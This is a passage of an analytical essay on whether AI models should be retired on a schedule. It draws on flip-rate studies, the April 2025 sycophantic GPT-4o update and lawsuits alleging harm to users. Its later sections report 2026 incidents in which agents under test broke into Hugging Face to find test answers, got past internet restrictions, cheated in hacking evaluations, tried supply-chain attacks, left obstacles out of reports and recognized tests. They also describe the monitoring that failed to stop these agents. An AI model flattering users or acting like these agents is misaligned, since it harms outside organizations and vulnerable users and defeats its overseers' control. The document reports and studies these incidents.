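A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next without any upgrade. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of the same fourteen models, between which 5.4% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The number of flips ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 of 294 questions for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A flip rate of a few per cent from a single run may therefore be mostly noise.

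To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each for two of the upgrades that Sheng and Lu also tested. In the Llama upgrade, a quarter of the changes that a single run flagged were within the noise, and the single run missed 42% of the changes that repeated questioning found.

The Qwen upgrade reliably improved answers to 306 questions and reliably worsened answers to 254. On half of these 560 questions, the share of right answers changed by at least 90 percentage points, far too much to be chance. The losses were also partly concentrated by subject. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, while Llama 3.1 got worse in physics. Qwen's average score rose by 2.8 points, so a law firm that saw only the average would not have known about the decline in law.

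### The same upgrade with two different prompts

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied language models on a practical task, grading from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed while changing the model, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asks for a grade directly. The other has the model score the passage against a list of questions, and software calculates a grade from those scores.

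In the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, 4.8% of cases went from right to wrong with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the list. Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the accuracy figures they report imply shares of all cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded only about half the cases correctly, so the upgrade's negative flip rates, in the sense used above, were about 11% with the direct prompt and between 22% and 26% with the list.

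Going back to the old model can break more answers than the upgrade did. With the direct prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of cases, and moving back broke 21.8%. The 15.1-point gap is the accuracy Llama 3.1 had gained, and there is a gap whenever the newer model is better on average. In the invented example, going back would restore 70 answers and lose 120. On this count, a rollback makes sense only if the new version is worse at the task or if the answers it broke matter more than the ones it fixed.

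A newer model sometimes does worse than the one it replaces. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under the direct prompt, 28.0% of cases went from right to wrong, while switching back would have done the same to only about 7%. With the list of questions, the same upgrade raised the share of correct grades. The direct prompt follows one that other researchers developed on an early OpenAI model, so the loss may be partly due to a poor match between prompt and model. An operator might recover much of it by rewriting the prompt, which would make this an early failure that fades, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that.

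Smaller upgrades broke fewer cases. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, and the upgrade from 3.7 to 3.8 broke only 2.3% of cases with the direct prompt. This fits the experience with aircraft, where engineers who redesigned a part could still use most of what they had learned. Frequent small changes to a model may disrupt users less than a rare, complete replacement.

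### Training a successor to keep old answers

Developers can try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new version to match the old one's outputs, giving extra weight to examples the old one had got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) credits Xie and others with another approach, which minimizes the new model's errors while keeping its negative flip rate below a set limit. In practice, the training enforces the limit by penalizing departures from the old model's outputs.

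Having several new models vote on each answer also produces fewer flips than using one, but running them all takes a lot of compute. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging their weights into a single model works as well. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on to the new version. This cut negative flips by up to 40% on multiple-choice tasks and 27% on summaries while keeping the gain in performance, which is useful but leaves most of the flips in place.

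Protecting old correct answers can also limit the number of new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that an image classifier which protects the categories it already knows may learn new ones less well. In one of Irankhah and Arif's tests, replacing an old search method broke 97 queries and fixed 1,274, while blending the two methods' results broke only 23 but fixed 896. On another set of questions, one way of blending reduced the losses and increased the net gain, so this tradeoff isn't inevitable.

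These methods can work against the purpose of scheduled replacement when the old model has undetected flaws. A developer can train the new version to copy only the old model's right answers, but only if someone knows which answers are right. If the old model gives a wrong dose that the test data record as correct, the new version is trained to keep giving that dose, so it starts with fewer early failures but has the same hidden flaw.

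### Small predictive models left in place

The best-known figure for how often models get worse when left in place comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* found that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset lost quality over time. The combinations paired four standard kinds of small predictive model, including a linear regression and a simple neural network, with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices.

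Each simulated deployment began on a random date. Vela and colleagues trained the model on the year before that date and tested it on data from some days or months later. They then divided its error at that age by its error when new:

relative error = error at age t / error at age zero

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The study excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted badly from the start, so neither can explain the result.

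The 91% figure doesn't measure how fast or how much the models declined. Some got worse gradually, and some did well for a year and then failed abruptly. Others kept a similar typical error but became less predictable. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear regression stayed accurate for several. Replacing both at the same age would have been too late for the neural network and needlessly early for the linear regression.

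Vela and colleagues consider regular retraining the obvious remedy, but they warn that it can also fail, for instance when a model forgets what it had learned. They describe deciding whether to retrain as a choice between two evils. However, all their models predicted a number from recent records, whereas a language model that helps someone write a letter depends much less on recent data.

### Language models in a changing world

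There is more recent evidence that language models fall behind as well. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on web text from a single year each and tested them on text from other years. Performance worsened steadily as the gap between the years grew, and more so when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for a model that stays in service.

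The effect on a finished product is less clear. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions from different dates. With more recent material, both versions did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested how well language models predict events, using about 31,500 questions generated from daily news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average performance fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Part of that fall comes from losing the benefit of hindsight, since the models may have read the outcomes of the earlier events during training. Giving them recent news articles improved their answers, but the decline persisted. Search can therefore provide some of the benefit of replacing a model, but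 not all of it.

A new model may not be fully up to date either. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy fell roughly linearly as medical guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. This suggests that models learn the last few years before the cutoff less well than earlier years, so replacing a model removes only part of the gap in recent knowledge. Newer models may also fall behind sooner. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites work by Zhu and others in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the period after their release.

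The decline can depend on how researchers write the questions. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline over 26 months on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a decline appeared when the models had to fill in blanks from the same papers. To learn whether a model is getting out of date, an operator would have to test it on the kind of request its users make.

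Users are unlikely to notice outdated answers on their own. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six small open models about facts that change, such as who governs a state or coaches a football team. The models gave outdated answers as confidently as correct ones, and methods that look for uncertainty detected them barely better than chance. A detector trained on the models' internal activity did much better, ranking an outdated fact above a current one between 83% and 95% of the time. A provider could use such a detector to decide when to look something up, or as a signal for on-condition replacement. However, it wasn't built to find answers that were wrong from the start.

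### Whether the new errors fade

A flip rate compares two versions at one moment. It is good evidence that new versions introduce new errors, but it can't show that those errors become rarer as a version ages. If the weights and settings stay the same, the 70 broken answers in the example will still be wrong in two years. Users will encounter them less often only if the provider works around them or people stop relying on those answers. None of these studies followed a version in service to check whether this happens.

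The studies of models left in place don't supply the missing evidence. Vela and colleagues' simulated deployments had no users or repairs, so they could not show early failures that fade through repair or learning. The tests with dated questions vary the age of the material and leave out everything else that happens to a product.

The flip rate therefore can't serve as the early excess in the formula for the best replacement interval. A flip rate of 10% breaks 70 of the 700 answers, but the early excess depends on whether anyone deals with them. Suppose users ask each question once a month. If they or the provider deal with half the remaining broken answers after each month, users meet 70 errors in the first month, 35 in the second, and about 140 in all. That total is an early excess, and every replacement with the same flip rate would bring it back. If nobody deals with the broken answers,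 users meet 70 errors every month, so the errors are part of the new version's settled rate and the early excess is zero.

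## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Because the update lasted less than a week, there is a public record of it from training to withdrawal.

GPT-4o was a series of versions under one name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates in just under a year, each involving new training, so the average version lasted about two months.

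### From training to rollback

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

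The new version did well on test questions about subjects such as maths and coding. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

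The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about the update. One of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users too much. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says some testers found the behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it.

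OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away, and on Sunday OpenAI decided to withdraw it. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and it says this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first post about the incident.

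### A new fault that had passed the checks

This is close to what the objection to scheduled replacement predicts. OpenAI moved its users from a version about a month old to one that was noticeably worse from its first day. The case only partly tests the first premise, because OpenAI withdrew the new version too soon for much comparison between its early and later performance. Its failure rate fell once, on Sunday night, when OpenAI changed the instructions given to the model.

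The update gives stronger support to the third premise, that testing does not remove early failures. The new reward signal favoured answers that users liked, and the A/B test then measured almost the same thing, so it was poorly suited to catching this fault. A larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

A test for sycophancy could have caught the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. Some OpenAI staff also noticed the problem just by talking to the model. The early failure happened because of how OpenAI tested the model and weighed the results, and a company can improve both.

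### Why it lasted only days

A single answer could reveal the flattery, and people shared the funniest examples. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The people in the A/B test had presumably received similar answers, but OpenAI looked at their combined ratings and habits, which made the fault look like an improvement.

The number of users also helped expose the fault. In two days, 500 million weekly users give a model as much use as 500,000 would in five and a half years. A few thousand users might have been enough to reveal a fault this common, but a model with few users could reach its retirement date before anyone encountered a fault that affects one conversation in a million.

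OpenAI also had the March version ready to restore. This required no new training, and OpenAI already knew how that version behaved with hundreds of millions of people. Waymo, by contrast, needed weeks and another new version to fix its school bus fault.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The same difficulty appeared in the tests of negative flips, where returning to an older model often broke more answers than the upgrade had.

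### Rollback when the old version has to go

If a rule had required OpenAI to permanently withdraw the March version the day its successor arrived, the company could still have changed the system prompt on Sunday night, but it would have had nothing to restore on Monday. It would have had to keep the sycophantic version running while it rushed to train another, with the usual risk of new faults.

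A schedule could require the provider to keep the old version on standby until the new one has been in service for some time. OpenAI already lets some old models overlap with new ones, mainly to give customers time to adapt. According to its release notes, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and another model, o3, after 90. A 30-day overlap would have easily covered the April update, but it would have ended just before the first known event involving Waymo's school bus fault, which came 33 days after the software's release.

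To move everyone back to an old model within a day, a provider needs the old weights, the instructions and filters that went with them, and enough computers to serve all its users. Leaving the old model in a menu for paying customers is not enough. With a yearly schedule and a 90-day standby period, a version with a hidden flaw could also return to service when it is 15 months old. That seems a small drawback compared with being unable to undo a bad release. But an overlap of a few months would not help with harm that takes a year to come to light, which plaintiffs say happened with the older GPT-4o.

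### Harms alleged against the older GPT-4o

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 0 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive puzzling emails from users | 10 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies; OpenAI releases and withdraws the update | 11 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default; Raine's parents sue | 15 |
| October 2025 | Altman says GPT-4o was harming some users | 17 |
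| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT for consumers | 21 |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Raine's parents, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts several years before he used it.

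Many similar claims followed. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits in early 2026 over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Eight US states filed their own suits in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these as accusing the company of falsely presenting its products as safe. Courts have not yet decided whether these claims are true.

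Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and the April update for about four, which helps explain why these numbers make the slow harm look far worse than the harm from a few days of flattery. If all 300 of the Human Line Project's cases had involved GPT-4o and been spread evenly over its time in service, about two would have fallen in any four-day period. The counts show that the total harm may have been large, but not that GPT-4o became more dangerous with age or was safer per day than the update.

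### Long conversations and long service

GPT-4o's safeguards appear to have weakened as conversations grew longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. According to Edelson PC's reading of test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, GPT-4o responded properly to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. The two sets of questions may also have differed in ways other than length.

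Some harms alleged against GPT-4o required a person to use it for a long time, but they did not require the model to be old. A long conversation can take place on a model's first day. If the weakness in long conversations was there from the start, testers could have found it before release by holding longer ones, and retiring the model on a set date would have removed it only if the successor handled long conversations better.

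Raine's conversations lasted about seven months, which at the average pace of OpenAI's updates would have spanned three or four versions of GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had a memory feature, on by default, that carried personal details from one conversation to the next. If the allegations are right, the harm kept building up even though OpenAI was replacing versions every couple of months. A schedule that counted every update as a replacement would have made no difference.

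A limit on the whole GPT-4o series might have done more. A one-year limit would have ended the series in May 2025. That was a month too late for Raine but before the summer, when, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account, ChatGPT acted as a yes-man for some people who spent hours with it every day. A six-month limit would have ended the series in November 2024. Whether either limit would have prevented harm depends on what would have replaced GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was not available until August 2025.

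People did use the model differently as it aged, which is a kind of wear-out. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. Tests suited to homework help would then have missed what mattered when people asked for such advice. Edelson PC also blame OpenAI's decisions, alleging that the company loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in May 2024 and again in February 2025. If so, part of the apparent wear-out came from product changes that OpenAI could have reversed without replacing the model.

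### How a known danger stayed in service

OpenAI was also slow to see the harm because it was not looking for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Some employees had worried since 2020 about emotionally vulnerable people using the company's technology. One of the first signs of ChatGPT's new behaviour came in March 2025, when users emailed Altman and other leaders to say that it understood them better than any person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's automatic systems flagged two or three of Raine's messages a week for self-harm in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. If that is right, the company could have noticed the danger earlier without retiring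 a model.

The danger was known by the summer of 2025, but GPT-4o remained available for most of the year. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August, but soon restored access for paying customers after strong protests from users. In October, according to To Vima, Altman said that GPT-4o was causing some users harm they didn't want, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

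OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages, and the January announcement changed nothing for developers who used it in their own products.

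Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan, which no doctor approved, for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

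If the August withdrawal had been final, Wan would not have had GPT-4o to consult in ChatGPT that winter, though another model might have given similar advice. A company may know that a popular model is harming some people and keep it because customers want it. A retirement date that the company cannot move would take that choice away, which is a better argument for a fixed date than the usual one about undetected flaws. A rule requiring the company to withdraw a model once there is good evidence of serious harm would also take that choice away, and it would have applied to GPT-4o sooner than most retirement dates.

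OpenAI found that GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, gave undesirable answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. In this respect, GPT-5 was safer when new than GPT-4o was after 15 months. But the improvement came from different training, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o because it had a better model, not because a schedule required it.

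Allegations of harm also continued after GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit over conversations with ChatGPT between January and April 2026. In a conversation on 30 March, more than six weeks after consumers lost access to GPT-4o, Habib is said to have asked directly about ending his life.

Retiring a model may itself hurt people who have become attached to it. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist feared that its removal could lead to suicides. Frequent replacement might prevent attachments from forming, or it might make people go through the loss more often. Raine's case gives some reason to doubt that it would prevent them, since an attachment can apparently survive several updates under the same name.

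### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the April update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

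Later launches only partly support this. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements, as it should have been if the company now tested for sycophancy. But it needed an update within about two months. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable responses in OpenAI's tests then rose from 77% to 91% for conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. If the lower figures describe GPT-5 as first released, either OpenAI had not yet run these tests or poor results did not stop the launch. OpenAI was still adding safeguards for danger that emerges over time in May 2026, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

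The pressure that had favoured the April update continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The eight states now allege that OpenAI has rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block bad releases, because they rarely hear about versions that were never released.

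Better evidence of change comes from an internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026. The model, built to work alone for long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not detected. Only a limited group was using it, under monitoring, so OpenAI could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and restore access. This kind of supervised use, a form of burn-in, would probably have exposed the flattery of April 2025 if someone had read the conversations as well as counted the ratings. A trial of a few weeks would have been much less likely to reveal a dependence that took months to form.

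## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 and the age of the models

During 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organizations' systems without permission while their developers or outside testers were training or testing them. Supervised use before release can protect customers from a new model's faults, but it protects outsiders less if the model can reach their systems from inside the laboratory. The objection to scheduled replacement is based on failures after a version enters service, and these cases suggest that failures during training and testing should count too.

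### What the companies disclosed

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model until September, played a smaller part.

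In June, OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government websites without authorization during training and evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent opened non-public files there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

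Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during its own tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and traced the tests back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times says only that Google's and Meta's systems also penetrated other companies' systems during tests.

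| Case | Model | Date (2026) | Phase | Age since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal and other Australian sites | Not named | June | Internal training and evaluation | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Research model; GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller part | July | Internal evaluation | Never released; Sol probably under three months |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | Not named, but not GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled | 20 September | Training | Still in training |
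| Anthropic: three organizations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | From April; disclosed 30 July | Internal evaluation | Internal model unreleased; others unknown |
| AISI: people and organizations outside the test | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Outside evaluation | Probably under four months |
| Google and Meta: other companies' systems | Not named | Not given | Testing | Unknown |

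The two ages are upper limits based on AISI's list of publications, where evaluations of the models' predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, appeared in the spring. The gaps in the table are typical of incident disclosures, which often omit the version needed to look up a model's release date. The security company Manifold lists 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version.

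### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face began with behaviour that appeared during training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for help, although the agents were supposed to work separately. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

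Unlike infant mortality, this behaviour became more common over time. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not meant to touch and shared data with other agents, and that training had reinforced the probing. A failure curve that starts on the release date omits this period, and a research model that is never released has no such curve. AISI drew a similar conclusion from the year's incidents. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes its warning that harm may arise when capable agents exceed their authority in internal research settings.

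If each replacement requires another round of training and testing, the harm from that round adds to the early excess. Suppose that, in the running example, preparing each version harms outsiders as much as its 4 early incidents harm users. The best interval then rises from 20 months to about 28, with a long-run rate of 1.07 incidents a month. Keeping the 20-month schedule would make the rate only slightly higher, at 1.10, but replacing the model every three months would raise it to 2.90.

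However, this applies only to versions that a developer trains only because of the schedule. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later. A company releasing models at that pace could meet a yearly retirement date without training any extra models. The research model that attacked Hugging Face would have existed under any retirement rule, since OpenAI did not build it to replace another model.

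A schedule is more likely to add training rounds at a developer with few models, or during a pause in training. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models until it was confident it had fixed the problem. If its main product had been due for retirement during that pause, the company would have had a reason to resume training early.

Part of the danger before release comes from weaker safeguards. OpenAI did not give the agents in its hacking tests the same protections as its public products. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. The weights were the same in both conditions, so neither age nor capability can explain the difference. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted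 its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Such safeguards carry over well because they protect against any model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI published these rules on 26 August, and the agent still reached the outside chatbot less than four weeks later, so the safeguards did not carry over completely. But the September incident was much smaller than the attack in July.

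### Released models in unusual tests

GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product, but the circumstances suggest that its part in these incidents was not an ordinary early failure. For the July test, AISI turned off the filters that block hacking and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause, according to OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that no agent had to escape from anything. The configurations were not commercially available, IT Brief UK notes, so the incident is little evidence of what customers would have experienced that month.

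The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. In the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that should have given up kept looking for other ways to get the answer. Customers can create similar conditions without meaning to. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, says the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away.

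In July, AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes cheated in hacking evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Pan and colleagues trace failures in such tests to four levels: an agent finds a way out, continues past the intended boundary, affects real systems without authorization, and reveals weak oversight of the test. A successor might behave better on the first three, but retiring a model does not strengthen oversight. The OpenAI staff who saw the June alert would have had the same rules to follow whichever model had triggered it.

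The test set-up cannot be the whole explanation, though. AISI had been running hacking tests for years, yet it called the behaviour in its July test "possible, sustained, and new". Something about the 2026 models made a difference, and the most obvious candidate is that they were better at hacking.

### Newer models are usually more capable

A simulated test that AISI published in September looks at first like evidence against new models. It measured how often three OpenAI models completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the simulated targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release, in 29.2%. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally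 often, each had at least 48 runs, with at least 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the test compares different versions rather than one version at different ages. Sol's weights were the same in September as on its release day, so under the same settings it would have scored about 6.3% on either date. What OpenAI and its customers built around Sol and learned about it might have made it safer during its time in service, but a simulation leaves out most of that.

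A difference in capability could explain much of the gap. The share of runs with a completed attack depends on how often the model tries and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models tried in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The completed shares would be 6.3% and about 29%, although the two models were equally inclined to attack. AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned activities more often, so it was probably more inclined to attack. Even so, capability may also affect how often a model tries, because a model that cannot find a way to attack has less opportunity to start.

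GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on another AISI test, in which the models had permission to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Astra discovered and exploited several unknown software flaws that Sol had missed.

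Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have prevented some of Astra's attacks by saying no. AISI warns that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated.

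OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking of the two models. The company built the test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the usual product safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for including this result but not AISI's, which appeared only in the system card.

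The two results are compatible. OpenAI had stepped up training against the behaviours behind the Hugging Face incident, so Astra's 0% may show that what OpenAI learned from older models carried over to the new one. AISI tested a different kind of attack, and that training seems to have helped less there. A new model can therefore be safer than its predecessor on the behaviours its developer trained against and still be more dangerous in another way.

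If capability is the main cause, a more capable model may remain more dangerous for its whole time in service, whereas an early excess of incidents fades. Suppose a version's settled rate rises by 0.02 incidents a month for each month later that it is released. In the running example, this would exactly cancel the wear-out, and the best policy would be never to replace the model. But that would be because successors are more capable, and replacing a model with an equally capable one would not add this danger.

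A more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but the two behaved similarly on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of the exceptions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI found that it was easier to trick into giving harmful answers and had to adjust its refusals. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, so similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they would be for an older model.

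### A comparison that would isolate newness

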